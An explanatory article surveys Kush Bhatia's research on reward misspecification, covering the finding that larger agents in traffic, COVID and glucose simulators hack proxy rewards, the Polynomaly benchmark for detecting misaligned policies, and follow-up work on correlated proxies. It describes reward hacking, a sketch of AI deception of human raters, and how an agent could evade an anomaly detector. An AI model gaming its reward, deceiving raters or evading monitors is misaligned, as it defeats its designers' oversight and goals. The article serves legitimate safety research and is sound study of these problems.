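# Kush Bhatia's research on reward misspecification and reward hacking

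## Kush Bhatia's career and the problem of specifying objectives

Kush Bhatia is a machine learning researcher who studies what happens when engineers give a learning system the wrong objective, and how the system can learn a better one from people. He received his PhD from the University of California, Berkeley in 2022, worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and then joined Google DeepMind. He wrote nearly all of his papers with co-authors, who share credit for the conclusions.

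Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and acts, and a *reward function* returns a number. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions from what it observes is its *policy*. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

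Here π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The rewards are the only part of this formula that reflects the designers' intentions, so if the reward function is wrong, a better training method produces an agent that is better at pursuing the wrong objective.

Suppose a video site wants satisfied users, but its engineers reward the recommender for watch time because that is easier to measure. Satisfaction is the *true reward*, the score that reflects what the designers want. Watch time is the *proxy reward*, the score they train on, and *reward misspecification* is the mismatch between the two. The mismatch may do no harm at first, since people tend to watch for longer when they like what they see. But a good enough recommender may learn to promote cliffhangers and outrage that keep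 people watching past midnight, so that watch time rises while users come to resent the site. The recommender is working as trained, but it is *reward hacking*, which means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the mismatch, at the expense of the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives YouTube as a real case, where an emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction, and then uses simulated agents to study how hacking grows with capability.

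### Bad data and bad assumptions: the work in Bangalore

Bhatia earned a computer science degree at IIT Delhi and then spent two years at Microsoft Research in Bangalore with Prateek Jain and Manik Varma, according to the announcement of his January 2022 talk, *Learning When Objectives Are Hard to Specify* (Bhatia, 2022). His 2015 papers support this account, including one with Jain and Purushottam Kar that lists all three authors at Microsoft Research India.

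*Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) is about a different way for a learner to go wrong. Regression fits a line, or its equivalent in many dimensions, to a set of data points, and a few wildly wrong points can move the fit almost anywhere. The paper assumes an adversary who sees all the data and the correct answer before choosing which responses to corrupt and by how much. Its algorithm, TORRENT, first fits all the points. It then keeps a fixed share of the points, chosen for having the smallest errors, and refits on those alone. It repeats these two steps, choosing from all the points each time. Legendre recommended throwing out bad observations in much this way in 1805. Bhatia, Jain and Kar proved that, for suitably well-behaved data, the procedure converges quickly to exactly the right parameters.

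For Gaussian data, the proof covers cases where the adversary corrupts fewer than one response in 65, but a variant of TORRENT still did well in a test with 50,000 dimensions and about 40% of responses corrupted. It also ran more than 20 times faster than the best competing solver. If half the responses are corrupted, no algorithm can tell which line is the real one, because the adversary can make the corrupted points fit a different line perfectly.

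Because of this limit, the same kind of robustness would not help the video site. TORRENT works because most of the data is clean and the bad points stand out. A recommender trained on watch time gets the same skewed signal from every viewer, so discarding outliers would not reduce the mismatch.

In the other 2015 paper, *Sparse Local Embeddings for Extreme Multi-label Classification*, Bhatia, Jain and colleagues worked on extreme classification, the task of tagging an item with the right few labels from a huge set, such as Wikipedia's million or so categories. The leading methods compressed the labels into a few hundred numbers, assuming that labels overlap enough for a simple linear summary to capture them. The paper rejected that assumption. An earlier version, *Locally Non-linear Embeddings for Extreme Multi-label Learning* (2015), reports that on a large Wikipedia dataset, a 500-dimensional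 summary still missed 90% of the structure, largely because some 300,000 labels appeared in fewer than five documents each. The new method preserved distances only between items with similar labels, and tagged a new item by looking at its nearest neighbours. Its accuracy on that dataset was 56%, compared with 20% for the leading compression method.

In his Berkeley thesis, Bhatia follows the same pattern of finding a convenient assumption, showing that it fails, and then repairing the method, but the assumptions are about people rather than Wikipedia labels.

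### The thesis

Bhatia's advisers at Berkeley were Peter Bartlett, a learning theorist, and Anca Dragan, who works on how robots and other AI systems interact with people. His dblp bibliography lists papers from these years on control theory, streaming algorithms and a recurrent neural network small enough to fit in kilobytes. His papers on human objectives start in 2020.

In the announcement of the January 2022 talk, Bhatia says that systems that deal with people have to optimize for what those people want, but that it is hard for people "to precisely specify what it means to do the desired task well". One half of the talk is about choosing between models when people have compared them on several criteria at once. The other covers the effects of optimizing a misspecified objective too hard, including phase transitions, the capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes in kind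 and its true reward drops sharply. He warns that these transitions could make such systems difficult to deploy safely. This warning is about as close as he comes to a public position on AI risk or policy. He appears to have made no statements on either outside his papers and talks, so his views have to be inferred from those.

The thesis, *Learning when Objectives are Hard to Specify*, is more systematic. When people can't write down their objective, it can be inferred from their feedback, by asking them questions or watching what they do. Bhatia argues that this approach rests on three simplifying assumptions, any of which can be wrong.

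One is about how people represent their objectives. Methods usually assume that a person assigns each outcome a single score. But a viewer may want to be informed, be entertained, and get to bed on time, without a fixed rule for trading these goals off against each other.

Another is about how people's answers to questions relate to their objectives. A viewer asked which of two videos is better might pick the one that tempts them now over the one they would be glad to have seen. A system that takes the answer at face value learns to favor the tempting video.

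The last is about the learner. Even perfect answers are of limited use if the model learning the objective can't represent it. For example, a model that scores videos only by topic and length can't score them for accuracy.

The thesis studies these through theory and experiments on human comparisons and behaviour, with mixed results. For instance, inferring rewards from behaviour is extremely brittle in the worst case but fairly robust under reasonable assumptions about people. A separate part, which includes the experiments with Pan and Steinhardt, covers reward functions that designers write by hand. Writing the reward by hand avoids modelling how people answer questions, but it brings back the difficulty that made feedback attractive. Learning the reward from people relies on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong, and a designer may not notice which one has failed.

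### Stanford and after

Bhatia did his postdoc at Stanford in Christopher Ré's group, Hazy Research. In December 2024 the group listed him as an alumnus working as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Most of his Stanford papers are about improving the performance of language models, and their results apply to models from 2022 to 2024.

*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022), which Bhatia co-authored, addressed the brittleness of prompts, the written instructions that tell a language model what to do. Small changes in wording could change the model's answers, and users spent a lot of effort looking for the perfect prompt. The paper's method combines several imperfect prompts instead. The model turns a claim such as "John went to the park" into a question and then answers it, and different versions of these two steps produce a set of votes. A simple majority is unreliable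 because some prompts are much better than others and many lead to the same mistakes. The method therefore combines the votes using weak supervision, a statistical technique that estimates how accurate the prompts are and how much they depend on one another, without correct answers to check them against. Across 14 open models, accuracy rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points over ordinary prompting with a few examples. The gains were largest where the text given to the model contained the answer, and smaller for factual recall, because voting can't produce a fact that is missing from all the answers.

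Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues (2023), in *TART*, asked why a model that sees a few examples in its prompt does worse than the same model retrained on those examples. They trained a linear classifier on the model's internal representations to separate two causes, missing information and failure to use information the model already had. If the classifier did well, the information was there. Failure to use it accounted for up to 79% of the gap. Their fix was a small separate module trained only on synthetic problems, in which random points have yes-or-no labels that follow a random rule plus some noise. The training data contained no language, but when the module was attached to language models from three families, it beat learning from examples in the prompt by 18.4%. The paper's subtitle uses "reasoning" narrowly, to mean inferring a rule for sorting things into two classes.

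Two other papers from the period are closer to the thesis. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), again including Bhatia, looked for a simpler form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then trains the language model to score well. The reward model is a proxy reward, so the language model can learn to exploit its errors.

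SuperHF keeps the reward model and drops PPO. The language model writes a batch of answers, typically 16, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on it as if it were an ordinary example. Then the cycle starts again. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, and the mathematics of RLHF shows why one is needed. With the penalty in place, the ideal model gives each answer x a probability proportional to

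p₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for that answer, R the reward model's score and β the strength of the penalty. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability piles up on whichever answer scores highest, however strange it may be.

SuperHF, whose penalty takes a slightly different form, showed much the same thing in practice. Without the penalty, the model reached its highest scores by giving nearly the same answer to everything. With a substantial penalty, it scored slightly lower and kept almost all of its original variety. SuperHF was also far easier to tune than RLHF. Over a range of training settings, reward rose in 85.4% of SuperHF runs and 15.0% of RLHF runs. With good settings for both, the two were about equally stable, but SuperHF took roughly six times as long to train.

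These results show less about the true reward than the scores suggest. Mukobi and colleagues measured hacking mainly by how similar a model's answers were, which detects repetition but not flattery that is worded differently each time. They also graded answers with a second reward model, trained on different prompts, but its scores were much like the first's, so a flaw common to both would not show up. For a more independent test, they had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers. The SuperHF model that started from an instruction-trained base ranked first of eight. The one that started from a raw base model fell behind simpler methods despite its improved reward score, and the researchers suspected over-optimization. GPT-4's preferences were also circular, since the top-ranked model lost head-to-head to another model, which lost to a third, which lost to the top-ranked one. No single score can represent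 such preferences, but the first of the thesis's three assumptions requires one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) later included SuperHF in its catalogue of methods.

The other paper, *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, including Bhatia, 2024), uses a language model to help write rewards. A simulated robot that earns reward only when a door is open may go a very long time without earning any, so engineers usually add intermediate rewards by hand. An earlier system, Eureka, used a language model to write these and improved them by search, using 80 training runs per task. In the 2024 paper, the language model has an easier job, writing a few lines of code that estimate how far along the task is. The system sorts these estimates into bins, counts the agent's visits to each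 bin, and gives a bonus proportional to 1/√c, where c is the count. On 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, it reached an average success rate of 0.59 with four training runs per task, slightly better than Eureka.

In the paper's comparison most relevant to misspecification, the researchers used the same progress estimates directly as the reward, and success fell to 0.45. They think counting visits tolerates crude estimates better. This is plausible because the bonus for a bin shrinks each time the agent returns to it, so a badly measured bin can't keep yielding the full bonus. Counting visits doesn't make up for every bad estimate, though. Without a small library of helper functions to guide it, the language model included an irrelevant velocity in its estimate for one catching task, and success on that task fell from 0.76 to zero.

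The setting is also easier than the video site's because a simulator can tell whether the door is open. Sarukkai and colleagues relied on that check both in training and in picking the best of their four runs. Their true reward was too rare to learn from easily, but they could always measure it. Later work breaks tasks up further. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes Eureka and similar systems for treating each task as a whole, and writes separate guidance for a series of short subtasks.

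## How reward hacking grew with agent capability in four simulated environments

Before 2022, researchers had collected many anecdotes about reward hacking, but they couldn't tell from these whether a stronger agent would hack more than a weaker one. To measure this, Pan and colleagues chose simulated tasks in which they could compute both the proxy reward and the true reward. They trained agents on the proxy alone, then scored them on the true reward. They repeated this with agents of different capability to see when the true reward rose with the proxy and when it didn't.

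Bhatia and his colleagues varied what they called *optimization power*, the range of policies an agent can effectively search. A bigger neural network can represent more policies, and longer training gives the agent more chances to find a good one. Finer control over its actions and clearer observations also widen the range.

### Four simulators and nine proxy rewards

The first simulator models highway traffic. Most of the cars imitate human drivers, and the agent controls the few that are self-driving. Its job is to improve traffic for everybody, for instance by timing a merge so that the drivers behind don't have to brake.

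In the COVID simulator, the agent sets the level of social distancing rules for a population. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane along a river and scores points for shooting enemies. In the glucose simulator, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes.

The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks and sorted them into three types. A *misweighting* proxy includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. For example, a traffic planner who wants short commutes and gentle driving might penalize hard acceleration too lightly. An *ontological* misspecification captures the same idea with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. A *scope* misspecification covers too small an area or period, such as by measuring traffic speed only near the merge.

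| Environment | Proxy reward | Type | Did true reward fall in larger agents? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too light a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too light a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
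| COVID | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting, in place of game score | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Some of these proxies are very close to the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a later study that uses the same simulators, gives the terms and weights for its versions. Its traffic proxy combines speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward only replaces speed with commute time, keeping the same weights. The COVID proxy is further from the true reward. It gives infections a weight of 10 and much smaller weights to keeping restrictions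 low and changing them smoothly, but it omits political cost, which also has a weight of 10 in the true reward.

### What the larger agents did

In the main experiment, the researchers varied the size of the agent's neural network by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and the researchers identified a phase transition in four of those cases.

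Five of nine cases is only a little over half, which fits a change in the paper's wording. In the abstract of a 2021 workshop version, Pan and colleagues wrote that more capable agents "typically" exploit misspecified rewards better, but in the 2022 version they wrote "often". Misweighting did harm in one case out of four, and ontological misspecification in three out of four. This may mean that getting the proportions slightly wrong is safer than measuring the wrong thing, but eight cases are too few to establish that. Three of the four phase transitions came from the traffic simulator, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

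Other kinds of capability gave similar results in the cases the researchers checked. In Riverraid, they varied training time, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Both rewards rose at first, but the true reward then declined with more training, although the same kind of proxy had done no harm as networks grew. In traffic, they varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's accelerations. Agents with finer control earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the COVID simulator, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, and the true reward dropped slightly.

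#### The highway merge

The clearest case is a self-driving car on an on-ramp, trained to maximize the average speed of all the cars. In the talk *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) explained that small networks learned to time the merge so that nobody had to slow down much, and somewhat bigger ones did this more smoothly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and keep it there. This blocked the cars behind it from entering the highway, and the traffic already on the highway sped up.

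Some made-up numbers show why this pays. Suppose 21 cars each have 1,000 metres to go and all drive at 20 metres per second. The average speed is 20, and each trip takes 50 seconds. Now the merging car stops, and the other 20 speed up to 25 metres per second. The average speed rises to

(20 × 25 + 0) / 21 ≈ 23.8 metres per second

so the proxy reward has improved by almost a fifth. The 20 moving cars finish in 40 seconds each. If the stopped car eventually needs 600 seconds, the average commute is

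(20 × 40 + 600) / 21 ≈ 66.7 seconds

which is a third longer than before.

When the merging car stops, the cars' total speed drops by 20 metres per second, which the others can make up by each driving 1 metre per second faster. If they speed up by more than that, the average speed rises. The others save 200 seconds of commute time in total, so blocking the ramp makes the average commute longer once the stopped car loses more than 200 seconds. The stopped car's speed can't go below zero, so the average speed stays the same however long it sits there, but its commute time can grow without limit.

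Steinhardt pointed out that blocking the ramp maximizes average speed. The larger agents had therefore found the best policy for the reward they were trained on.

#### COVID and glucose

In the COVID simulator, agents were trained on a proxy reward that ignored political cost. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, while few people were visibly ill. This kept hospital use and the overall level of restrictions low, which is what the proxy rewarded. The larger agents' true reward was lower because imposing restrictions before the public can see a reason for them has a high political cost.

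Whether this is a failure depends on how much political cost ought to count. Many public health officials would welcome a policy that contained an outbreak early with mild restrictions, and might accept its unpopularity. The experiment shows that a capable agent will readily sacrifice whatever its reward leaves out, but not that the researchers' true reward, which they also chose, was the right one.

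The glucose case raises the same difficulty. The agents were rewarded for reducing the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Larger agents lowered the risk but raised the cost. At those prices, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so extra insulin saves money only if preventing a visit takes fewer units than that. A patient with good insurance may think the larger agents were doing fine, but one who pays for insulin out of pocket may disagree.

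Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same glucose simulator but reversed the roles, making health the true reward and cost the proxy. Their agents also hacked the proxy. Training on cost alone gave a median health score of about −599,000 over five runs, compared with −72,600 for the baseline, an ordinary treatment policy. Health and cost conflict when an agent pushes hard enough on either, so whether its behavior counts as hacking depends on which one is chosen as the true reward.

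#### When nothing went wrong

One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which the researchers called a "pacifist run". The true reward was the ordinary game score, which normally comes from shooting things. Larger agents did better on both rewards, even though the two seemed likely to conflict. They flew more skilfully, survived longer, and earned points by passing checkpoints.

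Some agents did find a bug. They got the simulator to hold the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock kept running, so the plane survived without shooting or going anywhere. This was also hacking, but it isn't among the five cases counted because the true reward didn't fall steadily with network size. It also shows how hard it is to predict from a proxy's definition whether it will fail. The designers had apparently meant the proxy to conflict with the score, but it worked reasonably well until some agents found the bug.

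### Why a good correlation did not prevent hacking

For the five failures, Pan and colleagues checked how closely each proxy tracked the true reward, and found hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive. A designer who tested such a proxy on existing behaviour would have had good reason to trust it.

The highway merge shows how this can happen. For n cars with speeds v₁ to vₙ, each travelling a distance d, the two quantities are

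average speed = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

average commute = (d / n) × (1/v₁ + … + 1/vₙ)

If all the cars drive at about the same speed, whatever raises one measure lowers the other. This relationship breaks down when one car is much slower than the rest, because 1/v becomes very large as v approaches zero. Almost nobody parks on an on-ramp in ordinary traffic, so data from ordinary traffic contain hardly any of the cases in which the proxy fails.

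Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a general account. They count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a "base policy", an ordinary way of behaving such as human-like driving. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy. The proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely reaches, and optimizing for the proxy gives an agent an incentive to seek out those situations.

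They tested the account in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators. In all three, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down once an agent had trained on the proxy. In traffic, the median true reward fell from −2,280 under human-like driving to −57,380 after training on the proxy. An agent trained directly on the true reward reached −930, so it was possible to improve on human-like driving.

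This is a stricter test than the one in the 2022 paper, where a larger agent only had to do worse than a smaller one and could still be better than the human drivers it replaced. The results of Laidlaw and colleagues make it harder to dismiss the problem as a bigger network helping slightly less than hoped. But they didn't repeat the comparison across network sizes, so they provide no further evidence for phase transitions.

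### Whether the phase transitions are real

The claim that hacking can appear suddenly is the paper's most important for safety, but also its least secure. The networks were tiny compared with current language models. The researchers marked thresholds on their plots where they saw the curve and the behaviour change, and didn't fit a statistical model that could distinguish a jump from a steep slope. They also built the proxies by hand and were interested in finding failures, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real reward functions go wrong.

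The last of these worries has a partial answer. According to Steinhardt, average speed was the default reward in the traffic simulator, which civil engineers use. So people working on traffic had already chosen the proxy that led to the most striking failure.

A more general objection came a year later from research on language models. Researchers had reported many "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the abruptness comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets full marks only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets full marks with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from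 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, so steady improvement looks like the sudden appearance of an ability.

When they rescored the same GPT-3 answers by how many digits were wrong, the jumps in arithmetic disappeared. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. They also warned that a curve can look like a jump if researchers test too few large models.

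This could also apply to the traffic agents, though less obviously, because commute time is continuous and has no pass mark. Commute time rises steeply at low speeds. If a merging car covers 1,000 metres at 20, 10, 5 and then 1 metre per second, its trip takes 50, 100, 200 and then 1,000 seconds. If each larger agent merged a little more slowly than the last, the true reward could therefore fall sharply without any sudden change in how the agents drive.

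The agents' behaviour is the best evidence against this reading. A car that times its merge and a car that parks on the ramp are following different strategies, whichever score one plots. An early lockdown and a late one are also different strategies, although a gradual shift between them is easier to imagine. Comparing an agent below the threshold with one above it can't rule out intermediate behaviour at sizes in between. Settling the matter would require many more network sizes near the threshold, several training runs at each, and a direct measure of behaviour, such as how long the merging car stands still.

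There is also a theoretical reason to expect sudden switches. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, an essay from 2023, Steinhardt imagined a system whose answers people rate from 1 to 7. An honest answer earns 6, a successful deception earns 6.5, and a deception that someone catches earns 1. If the system gets away with it with probability p, deceiving pays when

6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 6

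which means p must be above about 91%. A system that could succeed 90% of the time would never try, and at 92% it would always try. Steinhardt added that the chance of success varies from one question to another, which would blur the switch without removing it.

However, this explanation doesn't quite fit the merge. Blocking the ramp was the best policy for average speed at every network size, so the small agents would have benefited from it too, but they failed to find it or to learn it reliably. The reason is unclear, since keeping a car still hardly requires a large network.

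Evidence from other systems is mixed. The same essay cites work by Gao and colleagues on language models trained against a learned reward model, in which hacking increased along smooth curves that fit a formula. On emergent abilities in general, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points that remained under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported jumps were products of the analysis, but they did not rule out real ones.

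In *Future ML Systems will be Qualitatively Different*, an essay published in the same month as the paper, Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp ones. The objection about metrics concerns whether the change was sharp. Even if the traffic agents' behavior changed gradually with size, small agents still merged and large ones still blocked the road.

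Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from trends in weaker systems is not enough to ensure that stronger ones are safe. This holds even if the change in behaviour is not perfectly abrupt. A team that tested merging agents only below the threshold would have seen them drive more smoothly as they grew. The team could not have detected the later change from average speed, which kept improving when the merging car stopped, and would have had to observe the driving itself. The researchers therefore proposed Polynomaly, a benchmark for methods that detect misaligned policies from their behaviour.

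## Detecting misaligned policies, and what later research found

In Polynomaly, a detector receives a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible, and a second, unvetted policy. The detector has to classify the second policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. Pan and colleagues withheld the true reward because in traffic control or a pandemic it may be available only occasionally or never.

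They supplied three simple detectors, all built to the same recipe:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, five times for traffic or 32 times for COVID.
2. At intervals, record how probable the unknown policy makes each possible action. The interval is ten steps in traffic and one step in COVID.
3. Work out how probable the trusted policy would make each action in exactly the same state.
4. Compute a distance between the two sets of probabilities.
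5. Turn all the distances into one anomaly score, by taking either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The trusted policy never controls anything during the test. If the unknown policy has parked a car on the on-ramp, the detector compares what each policy would do next from that position. If the trusted policy would pull away, the distance between the two policies is large.

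The detectors use two measures of distance. Write P(a) and Q(a) for the probabilities that the two policies give to action a, and M for the average of P and Q. Then

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ P(a) log[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log[Q(a)/M(a)]

Hellinger distance = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance (which textbooks usually call the squared Hellinger distance) are both zero when the policies agree completely. Suppose that on one day of the simulated pandemic, the trusted policy would keep the current rules with probability 0.8 and tighten or loosen them with probability 0.1 each, while the unknown policy would tighten them with probability 0.8 and keep or loosen them with probability 0.1 each. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then about 0.31, out of a maximum of 0.69 with natural logarithms, and the Hellinger distance is about 0.33, out of a maximum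 of 1.

### How well the detectors worked

The benchmark contains 74 policies in five subtasks. One of the paper's three authors compared each policy's true reward with that of the others and labelled 38 of them problematic. The benchmark leaves out policies that this author considered ambiguous, so it is easier than real monitoring.

Pan and colleagues scored the detectors in two ways. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. F-1 combines precision, the share of flagged policies that really are problematic, with recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags:

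F-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F-1 depends on how high an anomaly score must be for the detector to flag a policy. The researchers reported F-1 at the threshold that gave the best result, which someone without the labels couldn't know. The table lists each detector's AUROC, then its F-1. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the F-1 from flagging every policy. The bottleneck is a highway that narrows from four lanes to one.

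| Subtask | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger | F-1 if all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 81.0%, 0.824 | 81.0%, 0.824 | 76.2%, 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6%, 0.818 | 74.6%, 0.818 | 57.1%, 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Merge, ontological | 23 | 7 | 52.7%, 0.583 | 55.4%, 0.646 | 71.4%, 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 88.9%, 0.900 | 88.9%, 0.900 | 74.1%, 0.857 | 0.857 |
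| COVID, ontological | 13 | 6 | 45.2%, 0.706 | 59.5%, 0.750 | 88.1%, 0.923 | 0.632 |

AUROC runs from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector falls below 60% on at least one subtask. Some of the F-1 scores look better than they are. In the first row, 7 of the 10 policies are problematic, so flagging all ten gives a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1:

F-1 = 2(0.7)(1) / (0.7 + 1) = 1.4 / 1.7 ≈ 0.824

All three detectors had a best F-1 of 0.824 on this subtask. That is the worst score possible, though it looks high, because any detector can reach it with a threshold low enough to flag everything. The range detector also scored the minimum in two other rows.

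AUROC is more informative here, since 81% means the scores carried some information about which policies were worse. But seven problematic and three acceptable policies make only 21 pairs, so the gap between 81.0% and 76.2% is a difference of one pair.

The best F-1, 0.923 on COVID, corresponds to catching all six problematic policies with one false alarm. The range-based detector may suit this task because a lockdown imposed too early involves a few sharp disagreements with the trusted policy, which hardly change the mean. On the merge with average speed as the proxy, where larger agents blocked the ramp, the two mean-based detectors did little better than chance, although anyone watching the simulation would notice a parked car. The trusted policy for that subtask was a network with one hidden layer of four units, and larger networks that drove well may also have acted quite differently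 from it.

The whole approach has this problem because distance measures how much two policies differ, not which is better. The trusted policy is only acceptable, and any better policy must act differently from it. A car that merges more smoothly than the trusted one can therefore get the same anomaly score as a car that refuses to merge. To tell them apart, a detector needs some information about what the designers want.

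Pan and colleagues also suggested adding a detector to the training objective, so that the agent loses reward for suspicious behaviour. They warned that the detector would have to be adversarially robust, meaning that it keeps working when an agent tries to evade it. During this training, the anomaly score becomes part of the proxy reward, and the agent can exploit its errors too. With a mean-based detector, for instance, an agent could copy the trusted policy nearly all the time and depart from it only at the few moments when doing so earns the most reward. Polynomaly can't measure this weakness, because all of its policies were trained without a detector.

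#### Asking people instead

An earlier method Bhatia worked on leaves the judgment to people. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing users what a robot does in the few situations where its choice matters. A state is critical if, according to the robot's learned estimates, the best action leads to a much higher expected reward than the average action. A state would be critical when the car in front brakes suddenly, but not when the only choice is between small steering adjustments on an empty road.

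In their main study, 60 people judged two simulated drivers. The drivers crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Some participants saw each driver in ten critical states, and others saw random states or a minute of driving. Only the people who saw critical states chose to take control from the second driver significantly more often than from the first. Their trust ratings also favored the first driver, but that difference was not statistically significant.

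People can recognise a bad action as bad, which a distance can't show. But when the reward is wrong, the method may miss important states, because the robot estimates the reward it trained on. It would pick out states that matter for average speed and might skip one that matters only for commute time. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their method also puts a heavy burden on users, who have to know the task well.

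### Later work on the same simulators

The 2022 paper has influenced later research most directly through its simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of the four, and a 2026 paper on robust optimization used them again. The first of these follow-ups came from researchers with ties to the original work, since Laidlaw had commented on a draft of the 2022 paper and his coauthor Dragan was Bhatia's adviser.

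Laidlaw and colleagues were partly responding to a theoretical result from Skalse and colleagues (2022), who asked when a proxy is safe to optimize. Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. According to Laidlaw and colleagues' summary, only a rescaled copy of the true reward is unhackable.

A small error in the weights is enough for a proxy to fail this test. Suppose the true reward is speed plus safety, and the proxy counts speed double. A change that adds 1 to speed and takes 1.5 from safety raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. But an agent may be unable to make that trade, or training may not find it, which may be why three of the four misweighted proxies in the 2022 paper did no harm.

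A standard that almost no usable proxy can meet doesn't help a designer choose one. Laidlaw and colleagues' looser standard, correlation under a base policy, also leads to a remedy. The agent may pursue the proxy, but it pays a penalty for spending time in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. They proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The proxy and true gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. The correlation is r, and χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the agent's pattern of states and actions differs from the base policy's. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 2.25, the guaranteed true gain drops to zero.

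The usual penalty in RLHF compares action probabilities, as the Polynomaly detectors do. This comparison can miss a dangerous policy as well as flag a good one. In the glucose simulator, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision looks almost identical to it when actions are compared one at a time, but the small differences build up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of this type can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

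In their experiments, penalizing changes in the states and actions an agent reached prevented hacking in all three simulators. In traffic, an agent trained on the proxy with this penalty closed 84% of the gap in true reward between the base policy and an agent trained directly on the true reward. The figure was 86% in the glucose task but only 11% in COVID, where the best variant they tried reached 21%. The equivalent penalty on action probabilities closed 73% of the gap in traffic but gave no improvement in the other two simulators.

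These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the best. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength, since the formula for it depends on r, which is also unknown. The COVID result may show another drawback, which is that an agent that has to stay near an ordinary policy can't adopt a very different one, even when it would be much better.

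Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a language model, using one learned reward model as the proxy and a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. A chatbot's reply counts as a single action in this setup, so penalizing actions and penalizing situations are equivalent. Without a penalty, the score on the larger reward model fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The standard penalty raised it to 16.81 and the chi-squared version to 16.94, a small difference. They didn't train directly on the larger reward model for comparison because they found that a language model could hack it too with enough optimization.

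### Language models that aim at the grader

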